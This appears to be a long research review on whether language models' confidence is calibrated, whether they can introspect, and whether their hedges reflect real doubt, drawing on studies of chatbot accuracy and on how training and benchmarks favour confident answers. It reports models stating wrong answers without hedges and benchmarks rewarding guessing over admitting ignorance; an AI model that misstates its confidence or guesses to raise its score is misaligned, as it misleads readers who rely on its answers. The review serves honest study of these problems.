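Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 of a model's own answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence and checked whether that group's answer was right. Across more than 650 experiments on trivia, difficult factual questions and mathematics, base models, which have learned only to predict the next token, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly. Small base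 models were about as well calibrated as large ones.

They also offer an explanation. Suppose that whenever 70% of a model's answers to a question agree, the majority answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could then predict its training text better by giving those majority answers a little less probability. Training rewards such improvements, so it should already have removed these errors, provided the adjustment is easy to learn. To make the adjustment, the model must have some information, before it writes the first word, about how its answers will be distributed.

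Nakkiran and colleagues tested this condition by training a small add-on to predict, from the question alone, what share of the model's answers would fall into each group. Models whose add-on learned this easily were also better calibrated. When base models reasoned step by step through mathematics problems, they could not foresee their final answers and were no longer well calibrated. On school mathematics, their majority answer was then almost always right but had only a weak majority, so the models looked less sure than they should have been. Many models further trained as assistants were also miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. People mostly use assistants, so the result for base models may not apply to the answers they read.

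Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside models, have looked for more specific signals. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) cites work identifying circuits involved in telling known entities from unknown ones. Ashuach and colleagues cite a finding by Tamoyan and others that a simple probe can predict whether a model will recall a fact correctly. A signal that a name is familiar would help when a model is asked about a station that hardly any text mentions. It would be less useful for a famous station with an obscure opening date, because the model could recognise the name without having learned the date.

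### Whether the signal is about the model or the question

A probe that predicts a model's errors might only be detecting hard questions. If the model's activations also contain information specific to its own knowledge, a probe trained on them should predict its errors better than a probe trained on another model's activations. Ashuach and colleagues tested this by training probes on one model's activations to predict whether a different model would answer correctly. They used five sets of factual and mathematical questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

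On the full sets of questions, another model's activations predicted a model's success about as well as its own did for two of the three models on factual questions and for all three on mathematics. But the models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions. Any two had the same outcome on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. A probe that detected whether Llama would succeed could therefore predict Qwen's success without any information about Qwen.

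The researchers then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, across every pair of models and every factual dataset, but no advantage in mathematics. The factual advantage emerged from the early-to-middle layers onward, which would fit the model retrieving a fact from memory and its activations reflecting whether the retrieval worked.

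So these probes mostly detect how difficult the question is, along with a small signal specific to the model. The difference hardly matters to someone deciding which dates to look up, since a good estimate of difficulty is useful whatever its source. It matters more for the claim that a hedge reflects the model's own state, because a model could learn to say "I am not sure" about questions that are hard for most models and be right fairly often without using any information about itself.

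### Why calibrated confidence still lets errors through

Yona and colleagues reviewed how well confidence signals separate right answers from wrong ones, and found AUROC values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. On biographies, which often involve obscure facts, GPT-4o-mini reached only 0.68 to 0.72. Kumaran and colleagues report a higher value, 0.90, for GPT-4o, but their questions made right and wrong answers easier to separate. For instance, a question about who had won an engineering award included "Golden Gate" among its four options.

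In the simulation described earlier, withholding doubtful answers also removed about half of the correct ones, even though calibration was nearly perfect. A hypothetical set of 100 answers shows why calibration did not prevent this.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| 70% | 40 | 28 | 12 |
| 45% | 20 | 9 | 11 |
| Total | 100 | 75 | 25 |

Every figure in the first column is exactly accurate, and the AUROC is 0.77. To bring the error rate among the remaining answers down to 5%, the developer has to keep only the top row, which discards 37 of the 75 correct answers, or 49%. The 28 correct answers in the middle row are discarded because they have the same score as 12 wrong ones. Calibration guarantees this mixture, since 30% of the answers labelled 70% must be wrong for the label to be accurate. Better calibration would not separate the correct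 answers from the wrong ones, because it could only make the labels more exact. To save the correct answers, the model would need new information that moved some of the 70% answers towards 100% and others towards 0%.

Yona and colleagues conjecture that models cannot cleanly separate right answers from wrong ones. As evidence, they cite probes that work on one kind of question and fail on another, and an attempt by Joglekar and others to train models to confess their faults, which worked for deliberate violations of safety rules but not for hallucinations. These results make the conjecture plausible but don't prove it. The model-specific figures in the review come from GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, both now several generations old, and the conjecture would be weaker if a method found information in newer models that separates right answers from wrong ones.

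### Errors made with high confidence

Some wrong answers rank near the top when answers are sorted by confidence. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, found that models can give false answers with high certainty even when they have the correct knowledge. Suppose a model can give the correct date for the station, 1921, in one context, but in another answers 1912 with very high probability. If it reported its confidence accurately, it would then state the wrong date without a hedge.

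These cases also cast doubt on the claim by Yona and colleagues that only more knowledge can remove confident errors. A model that learned a false date from a popular website lacks the right one, but the models in the Simhi experiments already had the right knowledge and failed to use it, so adding facts might not help. Simhi and colleagues found that such errors recurred across models and datasets and were distinctive enough to identify, so a specialised detector may be possible.

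Evidence on whether the activations expose these errors is mixed. Ashuach and colleagues cite work by Orgad and others showing that a model can encode the right answer internally while writing a wrong one. They also cite Chi and others, who found that when a model retrieves a false association from memory, its internal state looks the same as when it retrieves a true one. Both findings could be right if they apply to different errors. A probe may catch an error when the model also encodes the correct date, but miss it when the model has only the false one.

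### Whether models act on the signal

Information that researchers can extract from a model may play no part in how the model behaves. To test whether models use their confidence, Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions twice. The first time, it had to choose one of four options, and 63.7% of its answers were right. The second time, it could also decline to answer, and it declined 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence in the first round was a much better predictor of which questions it would decline than question difficulty, the availability of relevant information or the wording.

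The relationship was still loose. GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it answered in the second round rose only to 69.1%. If the AUROC of 0.90 held for these questions, withholding the same number of answers, lowest token probability first, would have left a set that was more than 80% correct. Part of the shortfall may come from telling the model in the second round that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one. Even so, the model seems to have made poor use of the information in its token probabilities.

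Kumaran and colleagues then intervened in a model's activations, which gives stronger evidence than a correlation. They used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and averaged its activations over 25 questions where it was confident and 25 where it was not. They added or subtracted the difference between the two averages, at varying strengths, while the model answered new questions. The model abstained 66.5% of the time with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time with the strongest push towards high confidence.

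This shows that something along that direction affects the decision. But the researchers chose the confident and unconfident questions by the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for declining. The direction may therefore include some inclination to decline as well as confidence about the facts. The researchers attribute 67% of the effect to shifts in confidence, but their statistical analysis measures those shifts partly by the probability of declining, so it cannot fully separate confidence from the inclination to decline.

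Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, studied this question with games adapted from research on animals. In the Delegate Game, a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate whose past results it has seen, and tries to maximise the team's score. A model that uses its own confidence should delegate the questions it is likely to get wrong. Ackerman checked whether models did so after allowing for surface cues such as topic, question length and rated difficulty.

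With surface cues removed, many models' decisions to answer still correlated with their earlier success, but only weakly. The correlation never exceeded 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. When token probabilities were used to measure confidence instead, the best model reached nearly 0.5. Surface cues often had at least as much influence on the decision, and models sometimes used them wrongly. For example, several models delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its team's accuracy above that of the better player, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

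In Ackerman's Second Chance Game, a model sees a question it has answered before, with the old answer hidden, and learns that the answer was wrong. To succeed, it has to work out what it would have said and choose something else. In a control version, the model learns only that its earlier response was lost. Several models changed their answers more often in the real game than in the control, but at best they made about half the changes they should have. Newer models tended to do better in both games. The latest models tested, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from August 2025, so current models may have improved further.

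### Whether models can report what is happening inside them

A model can more easily use a signal of its own uncertainty than describe it. It might decline a question much as a thermostat responds to temperature, without any representation of the fact that it is doing so. Lindsey calls a self-report introspective only if it is accurate, would change if the internal state changed, and was not simply inferred from the model's own earlier text. He also requires some internal representation of the state itself, but says that his experiments test this only indirectly.

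His main technique is concept injection. He records a model's activations when it reads "Tell me about bread", subtracts its average activations for the same request about other words, and treats the remainder as a representation of bread. He adds this to the activations in an unrelated conversation and asks the model whether it detects an injected thought. A yes counts only if it comes before the model mentions bread, because otherwise the model could notice from its own text that it was writing about bread for no reason.

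Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials with nothing injected. Injections did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, which rules out a general bias towards agreement. The method gives researchers a known internal state to compare with the model's report, which ordinary conversation cannot do. Lindsey stresses that the models still usually failed, and that they may have invented much of the detail in their successful reports.

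Later papers support the finding that models can detect an injected concept but raise doubts about whether they can identify it. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reproduced the core result in an open model, although in another model, Llama-70B, accuracy fell from 75.2% to 37.9% when the prompt included a document about introspection. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that two large open models could detect an injection but made up its content. Their most common wrong guess was "apple", whatever the researchers had injected. The paper argues that when the models named the right concept, it was because the injection had made them more likely to talk about it.

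*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B detects an injected disturbance. Some internal features keep the model's default answer at "no", and features that respond to the disturbance suppress them. Detecting the disturbance and naming it depend on largely separate mechanisms, which fits the finding that models can detect a disturbance without being able to name it. The base version of the model gave about as many false alarms as correct detections. In another family of models, the ability first appeared after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. In a comparison by Nakkiran and colleagues, the same kind of training made a model significantly worse calibrated, so the ability to detect a disturbance and a well-calibrated spread of answers need not develop together.

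None of these experiments injected doubt about a fact. The most relevant finding is a direction that partly separates the concepts Gemma detected from those it missed. It promotes words such as "facts" and "knowledge" at one end and suppresses "confused" and "ambiguous", and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* suggests that it may represent something like confidence. If the division between detection and naming also applied to doubt, a model might report that it was unsure but invent the reason, for example by saying "the sources conflict" when it lacked the date.

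Research on other kinds of self-report is split over whether models have special access to themselves. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of an answer helped to predict its behaviour more than an explanation of the same answer by a model from another family. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models how they would behave in particular situations. A model's own answer predicted its behaviour with a score of 0.24, while the average of other models' answers about themselves scored 0.35. Averaging gives an advantage by smoothing out noise in individual answers, but it doesn't explain why asking about the behaviour of capable AI agents in general worked as well as asking a model about itself. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that it is still unclear whether models have genuine metacognition or only imitate patterns from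 their training data.

### Which positions this evidence helps

Lin and colleagues, and others who want to train models to state their chance of being right, can use a real signal in the models. The AUROC values suggest how useful it will be. Training can turn the signal into accurate percentages, but the 70% group would still include both right and wrong dates, which supports the argument by Yona and colleagues for hedging such answers.

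The results on base models also support their own proposal, because how consistently these models give the same answer to a repeated question is a good guide to how often they are right. That link is weaker in many of the assistants people use.

The case for measuring confidence from outside the model is stronger than the case for either alternative, at least for deciding which answers to withhold. GPT-4o's decisions to decline left out much of the useful information in its token probabilities, which software could apply directly. Outside measurement cannot catch a false date that the model gives every time with high probability. For such errors, the evidence favours checking the answer against another source.

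## Whether the wording of answers follows that signal

Language models almost never put their uncertainty into words unless someone asks them to. Yona and colleagues showed this in 2024 with five models (OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and three sizes of Google's Gemini). The models answered questions from PopQA, which asks about people, places and works listed in an online database, and Natural Questions, which consists of queries that real users typed. Many of the PopQA subjects are obscure, so any model was bound to be unsure of some answers. The researchers removed ambiguous questions, so that disagreement between answers would reflect the model's doubt about the fact, and asked for a full answer in one sentence.

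The replies contained no hedges. Yet even the most confident model had an average intrinsic confidence of only about 0.8 on PopQA, so roughly a fifth of its repeated answers contradicted the one it gave. Faithfulness scores (cMFG) ranged from 0.52 to 0.57, close to the 0.5 a model gets for stating every answer without hedging.

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, repeated the test on 16 models and ten sets of questions covering general knowledge, science, mathematics and common sense. When the models were not asked to hedge, their average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, and their wording was almost fully decisive even when they were very unsure. Harder questions did not reliably lower the scores, but this offers limited reassurance because flat assertion can score about 0.5 on both easy and hard questions.

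### What happens when someone asks for hedges

Yona and colleagues tried telling the models to hedge whenever they were uncertain, and only then. In a further version of the prompt, they added four worked examples, two with confident answers and two with doubtful ones. The highest score was Gemini Ultra's on PopQA, which rose from 0.54 to 0.70 with the instruction alone, but adding the examples lowered it to 0.53. GPT-4's score rose from 0.53 to 0.58 with the instruction and to 0.63 with the examples. On Natural Questions, no version of the prompt produced a score above 0.59.

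The hedges that appeared correlated only weakly with the models' confidence. Models hedged some answers they would have repeated every time and didn't hedge others that changed from one attempt to the next. They also declined to answer about 10% of questions with the instruction, compared with 1% without it.

Another instruction told the models to give a vaguer answer when they were unsure of the details, such as "in the early twentieth century" for the railway station. Scores hardly changed, but cMFG does not measure whether a model's claims become safer. A vague answer that the model would repeat ten times out of ten may be more useful to a reader than a specific one it would repeat six times.

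The 2024 study's method of scoring decisiveness also has a problem. Liu and colleagues took 300 answers, added a hedge to each, and compared a judge model's scores with ratings that people had given to the same hedges. Scores from the 2024 setup had a correlation of only 0.21 with the human ratings, compared with 0.67 for Liu and colleagues' own setup. This casts doubt on the exact figures for hedged answers, but not on the main finding about default behaviour, because detecting that "It was 1912" contains no hedge doesn't require a sensitive judge.

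With the better judge, requests to hedge still achieved little. Liu and colleagues tried four wordings, including a plain instruction and an appeal to answer as a person would, but no wording was consistently better than the others. Even with the best wording for each model and each set of questions, average scores lay between 0.50 and 0.62. Only two of the 16 models were clearly more decisive, on average, on sets of questions where their average confidence was higher. One was a base model, and the other had gone through only the first stage of assistant training.

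More elaborate prompts helped a little. The researchers tested five models with twelve kinds of these prompts, including worked examples, assigned personas, promised rewards and permission to use filler words. The largest average gain over the plain instruction was 0.08. Giving Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini personality traits made them slightly worse.

### Prompts that describe the model as self-aware

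*MetaFaith* takes its name from its method, which also works through prompts. A capable model follows a master instruction to write a set of system prompts, the standing instructions a developer places before the user's question. These prompts ask the answering model to reflect on its confidence before it replies, or describe it as keenly aware of its own uncertainty. The most successful version combined that description with examples of hedging language. The method needs no training or access to the model's internals, so a developer can apply it to a commercial model.

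The self-awareness prompt improved faithfulness much more than the other prompts did. Average faithfulness over the ten sets of questions was up to 0.24 higher than with the plain request to hedge, and up to 0.30 higher than with no request. Different wordings of the prompt gave nearly the same results, and Liu and colleagues report that accuracy stayed largely the same. Human raters preferred the new answers to those from the plain request 83% of the time. Both prompts gave the models a reason to hedge, so this comparison doesn't show whether people would prefer the new answers to unhedged ones.

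Liu and colleagues' results on PopQA suggest that the self-awareness framing matters less than they claim in calling it crucial. With GPT-4o-mini, the plain request scored 0.57 and the full prompt 0.75. Adding only the examples of hedging language gave a score of about 0.69, and adding only the description of self-awareness gave 0.72. Three other models showed much the same pattern, with either addition alone producing at least half of the gain. The description might therefore work only by making the model more likely to hedge, without giving it better access to its own state.

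A model can also score 0.75 by wording every answer at a decisiveness of 0.5. So GPT-4o-mini could have learned to hedge when it is unsure and be direct when it is confident, or it could have started saying "I think" about nearly everything. Supporting the first explanation would require evidence that the model hedges more when its confidence is low than when it is high.

### Whether each hedge keeps one meaning

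A model could also use each hedge consistently for a particular level of confidence, even if people would use the same words differently. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tests 13 models for this consistency on 11 sets of questions. The models include GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are newer than any in *MetaFaith*, though both now have successors. All the models were told to answer briefly and to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain, so the results describe how models hedge when asked to.

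The study's basic quantity is the marker internal confidence (MIC) of a hedge E, the model's average intrinsic confidence over all S sentences in which it used that hedge on a given task:

$$\mathrm{MIC}(E) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s\,\text{containing}\,E} \mathrm{conf}(s)$$

Suppose a model uses "I think" in four answers about railway history, and repeated sampling gives those answers confidences of 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7. The MIC of "I think" is the average, 0.6, although the study required at least ten uses of a phrase. On new history questions, the model uses "I think" in answers with confidences of 0.5 and 0.8, which differ from 0.6 by 0.1 and 0.2, an average error of 0.15. On arithmetic questions, it uses the phrase in answers with confidences of 0.9 and 1.0, and the average error rises to 0.35. A reader who had learned from the history answers that "I think" meant about 60% confidence would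 greatly underestimate the model's confidence in its arithmetic.

The study averages these errors across all common hedges. It also measures how widely a model's hedges are spread within a task, by dividing the standard deviation of their MICs by the mean. A rank correlation measures whether the hedges keep the same order from task to task. A model whose hedges were informative would have small errors, a wide spread and a rank correlation near 1.

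| Model | Error, same task | Error, different task | Spread within a task | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

Within one task, hedges predict a model's confidence fairly well. When the task changes, the error in predicting GPT-5's confidence rises from 0.11 to 0.26. Part of the change is related to task difficulty. In GPT-5 and several other models, the same hedge tends to accompany higher confidence on tasks where the model is more accurate. Similarly, a person might say "I think" about a sum they have checked twice and about a historical date they only vaguely remember. To interpret the hedge, a listener would have to know which kind of question was harder for the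 speaker.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rises only from 0.08 to 0.12, but this may be because its hedges have the joint narrowest spread of any model in the study. If nearly all of them go with about the same confidence, that confidence is easy to predict from any of them, and a reader learns very little from the choice between "probably" and "possibly". According to the study, confidence on each task generally spanned the whole range from 0 to 1, so the models did have differences to report. Most answers could still have been near the top of that range, in which case some of the bunching would be unavoidable.

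The high rank correlations mostly reflect the difference between hedged and unhedged answers. The study counts the absence of a hedge as a marker of its own, and models are usually more confident when they don't hedge. Without the unhedged answers, the rank correlation falls from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though for one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, it barely changes, from 0.77 to 0.78. Some reshuffling is to be expected, since chance alone could swap two hedges with MICs as close as 0.62 and 0.65. Either way, a hedge from one of these models is some reason to check the answer, but whether the model chose "likely" or "perhaps" is weak evidence of how much checking the answer needs.

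Larger models used hedges more consistently but did not distinguish between them any better. Their MICs showed several distinct peaks on PopQA, which the study interprets as a few coarse levels of uncertainty within a narrow range. In plots for two models, the hedges used with high confidence also had the widest gap between the model's confidence and the confidence people would infer from the phrase. The study suggests that models may use such phrases automatically, and that hedges with a low MIC more often signal real doubt.

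This study also bears on the doubt about *MetaFaith*. It gave four models the same kind of self-aware prompt and measured the hedges again. The spread within a task fell in all four, for example from 0.29 to 0.13 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.22 to 0.15 in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The errors within a task rose slightly. So a prompt known to raise faithfulness scores made it harder to tell levels of confidence apart from the hedges. This fits the explanation that much of the gain comes from hedging more answers to a moderate degree, but doesn't prove it, because a model could still use two levels well, one for firm answers and one for doubtful ones, while its many hedges moved closer together.

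### Percentages and reasoning

A percentage avoids some of the drift, since "70%" has the same literal meaning in history as in arithmetic, but the model still has to choose the number well. Liu and colleagues cite a finding by Zhang and others that stated confidences cluster in narrow ranges, as hedges do. They also report conflicting evidence on whether stated confidence improves on token probabilities.

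Methods that improve a numerical confidence score don't necessarily improve the wording. Liu and colleagues combined a request to hedge with two techniques designed to match confidence to accuracy. Fact-and-Reflection has the model set out relevant facts and reason about them before its confidence is measured. SAR recalculates confidence from the tokens that matter most to the meaning. On PopQA, GPT-4o-mini's faithfulness fell from 0.57 to 0.21 with Fact-and-Reflection and to 0.13 with SAR. SAR changes the confidence estimate but not the model's prose, so its low score mainly shows that the hedges don't match that estimate. An older method that rescales confidence afterwards had mixed effects and sometimes raised faithfulness.

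Reasoning before answering gives a model more chance to detect a difficulty. The cleanest comparison in *MetaFaith* is between worked examples with and without reasoning steps. Including the steps raised average faithfulness in all five models, by 0.02 to 0.07, but the highest score was only 0.65. The newer models GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro can reason at length before replying, but their hedges are still closely bunched. Their results can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because these models also differ from the smaller ones in size and training.

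### How better wording can come with more false statements

None of the faithfulness scores measure whether an answer is true, so a model can score better on them while misinforming people more often. Suppose a developer tests two versions of a model on 100 questions about station openings. Version A states its answers without hedging and declines to answer when its confidence is very low. Version B answers every question and hedges the 40 answers with the lowest confidence.

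| Outcome | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 66 |
| Wrong, stated flatly | 20 | 6 |
| Wrong, with a hedge | 0 | 28 |
| Declined | 20 | 0 |

Version B expresses its confidence much better and gets six more dates right, but it makes 34 false statements, compared with Version A's 20. An evaluator who counts only unhedged errors would see a fall from 20 to 6. One who measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a right one would see a rise from 50% to 100%. Version B is safer if readers look up the dates in its 28 hedged errors, but Version A is safer if they copy those dates into a book.

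*MetaFaith* shows that a model's faithfulness and accuracy don't always rise together. In GPT-4o-mini, the two had a correlation of −0.45 across the sets of questions, so its wording tended to be more faithful where its answers were less accurate. The correlation was −0.61 for one model from the Tulu 3 family and +0.52 for the smallest Qwen model. These correlations compare one task with another, so they don't mean that better hedging causes errors. But nobody can infer a model's accuracy from its faithfulness score, so a developer who reports an improvement in one should also publish the other.

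### When chatbots admit that they don't know

Models seldom decline to answer in ordinary use, although declining is the clearest way to express doubt. The 1% rate in the 2024 experiments came from models simply told to answer, and Liu and colleagues found rates of 5% or less in all their settings. The Open Data Institute, a British research body, later asked chatbots about public services and checked their replies against official government sources. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, the models included Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 3 Flash and ChatGPT-4o. Many answers were correct, but the chatbots rarely admitted that they didn't know, and they attempted every query even when the response was incomplete or wrong.

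Whether a model says it doesn't know depends partly on whether it has been told it may. When Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o an explicit option to decline, it declined more than half of their questions. A citizen who asks about capital gains tax doesn't add that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer, so the developer has to tell the model in advance. The Open Data Institute also found that models given examples to follow, a common prompting technique, wrote less and were less accurate, and a larger share of their content was unsupported by the government's website. Developers who use examples to improve the wording of answers, as several of the experiments above tried to do, therefore need to check accuracy in the setting where people will use the model.

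Models still make enough errors for the lack of warnings to matter. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that the best models were wrong about a third of the time on a Google benchmark when it was released. Newer models may do better, and the error rate depends heavily on the questions. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 questions based on same-day BBC News reports. The best systems answered more than 90% of multiple-choice questions correctly, but their accuracy fell by 11 to 13% when they had to write the answer, which is how people normally use them.

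### The same questions every day for ten weeks

Laboratory studies estimate a model's confidence by asking it a question many times in quick succession. In 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, did something similar over ten weeks for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, putting 22 questions to leading chatbots every day. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff scored the replies by hand for factual accuracy, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Transparency included whether the chatbot communicated uncertainty and acknowledged its limitations.

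Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. Most of the faults were omissions. Several models gave one broad answer for the whole UK when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Some presented old information as current. In a few cases a model was clearly inconsistent, and one abandoned a coherent answer.

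TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news account of the report, names the five chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and gives examples of their errors. On 15 September DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes said that asylum seekers receive £8.86 a week, although the rate had changed to £9.95 in June 2025. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several models gave the correct year, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others.

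The football answers are the closest everyday parallel to the ten replies about the railway station. A chatbot that says 2025 one day and 2022 another has reason to hedge both times. The variation may not come from the model alone, since a product may search the web and find different pages, or its maker may update it overnight. Either way, the person asking sees only one of the replies. Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, said the real problem is that an answer sounds equally confident whether it is right, out of date or about something that hasn't happened yet.

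Several of these answers needed a missing detail rather than an "I think". An answer about the rules in England needs the words "in England", and an old benefit rate needs a date. On 4 August Gemini gave 12,210 as the number of people who had arrived in small boats in the first half of the year. It had apparently subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from a total of 14,526 up to 1 August. The subtraction was correct, but the result still included the arrivals on 1 August. If the reply had included both figures and identified the result as the chatbot's own calculation, a reader could have found the mistake. A faithfulness score would not detect such an omission in a chatbot that made it every day.

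Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate how often chatbots leave out something important, but a larger survey gives some idea. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini and Copilot questions about the news. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) reports that 45% of more than 3,000 responses had at least one significant fault. Sourcing problems affected 31%, factual errors 20% and missing context 14%. The chatbots have changed since then, and the version matters. In a separate trial of chatbots on false claims and fake images, Full Fact sampled three Gemini models through the developer interface and noted that it couldn't tell which version people were using in apps or online.

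A polished answer can mislead readers in the same way as one that lacks a needed hedge. Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* quotes its finding that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were also the most likely to contain buried errors. The company used its own AI model as the grader, and Anthropic asked to see the underlying data, so the result needs independent confirmation. Long answers with many citations may also be more likely to contain an error simply because they make more claims. Even so, readers would be wrong to take citations as a sign that an answer is safe.

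## How training removes expressed doubt and how it can put it back

To build a chatbot, developers train a base model to predict text, train it further to act as an assistant, and compare the result with rival models on public tests. Each stage favours confident answers, but researchers have found several ways to counteract this.

### Where the assured tone comes from

Language models sound confident partly because of the text they are trained on. In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues observe that base models learn from authoritative internet text and so rarely express doubt unprompted. Someone who writes a web page about a railway station and doesn't know when it opened will usually leave the date out. The training text therefore contains many examples of "It opened in" followed by a year, and very few admissions of ignorance in its place.

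Learning from text also guarantees that a model will have reason to doubt some of its answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that a base model's error rate on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, should be at least the share of those facts that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

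Training on human ratings adds to the pressure against expressing doubt. People compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that a reward model of the time gave plain statements an average score of 4.03. Statements with a strengthener, such as "I am certain", averaged 0.82, and hedged statements scored lower still. The people whose ratings were used to train such models also disliked hedges, but they did not favour strengtheners, which were slightly more common in the replies they rejected. Models trained on ratings nevertheless used more strengtheners than hedges, whereas base models and models trained only to follow instructions used more hedges.

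Newer reward models still have this bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) assumes that a reward model should rank a plain right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. Under this ranking, a hedge would raise the expected score only when the answer was likely enough to be wrong. All the reward models tested instead scored plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy in picking the right answer also fell by an average of 22.6% when that answer contained a hedge. After a correction that reduced the bias, the models scored direct wording higher in cases they had originally ranked correctly and hedged wording higher in cases they had ranked wrongly.

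### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

Most public tests mark each answer as either right or wrong. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular tests, on subjects including science, mathematics and software repair, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to grade replies from 1 to 10, but it may still score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

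Suppose two models can each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the others right. One answers "I don't know" to the remaining 30 and scores 70. The other guesses, gets six more right and 24 wrong, and scores 76. A league table would rank the guesser higher, so a developer who trained for a high rank would get a model that guesses. Access to a search engine doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search finds nothing conclusive.

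Kalai and colleagues propose the scoring rule described earlier, which deducts t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when p exceeds t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points and an answer with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.6 points on average, so the model should say "I don't know". The September 2025 version of the paper gives the penalty at this threshold as 2, which contradicts its own formula and would make it worthwhile to answer whenever the chance of being right is above 67%. With a penalty of 3, the cautious model in the example keeps its 70 points and the guesser drops to 76 − 72 = 4.

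Some exams for people work this way, including Indian university entrance tests and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want test makers to state the threshold in the question. When the penalty is hidden, a model that guesses more does best under light penalties and one that declines more does best under heavy ones, and developers can dispute which penalty is fair. Stating the threshold lets a single model do best at every threshold, for instance by answering "1912" when t is 0.5 and declining when t is 0.75. An examiner can check for this by comparing error rates at different thresholds, without asking the model for a percentage.

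This argument explains why models don't abstain better than it explains why they don't hedge. A test that checks only for the right year would give full marks to "I think 1912, but I am not sure", so hedging would not affect the score. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" leave out degrees of uncertainty. Better tests could remove the penalty for abstaining, but a developer who wanted good hedges would still have to train the model to produce them.

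### Teaching hedges by example

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer collects examples of good replies and trains the model to reproduce them. Lin, Hilton and Evans used this method in 2022 to teach GPT-3 to add phrases such as "high confidence" to its answers. They based the target confidence on GPT-3's measured accuracy averaged over many questions so, as noted earlier, it is unclear whether the model learned to assess particular answers.

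Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, instead trained models to express confidence that matches how consistent their answers are. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), samples ten answers to each question and calculates what share of the other answers are compatible with each one. It treats that share as the model's confidence and converts it to a phrase, using a table based on research into how people interpret such words. For example, a confidence between 0.55 and 0.70 becomes "likely", and one above 0.90 becomes "certain". A second model works the phrase into the answer, and the original model trains on the results.

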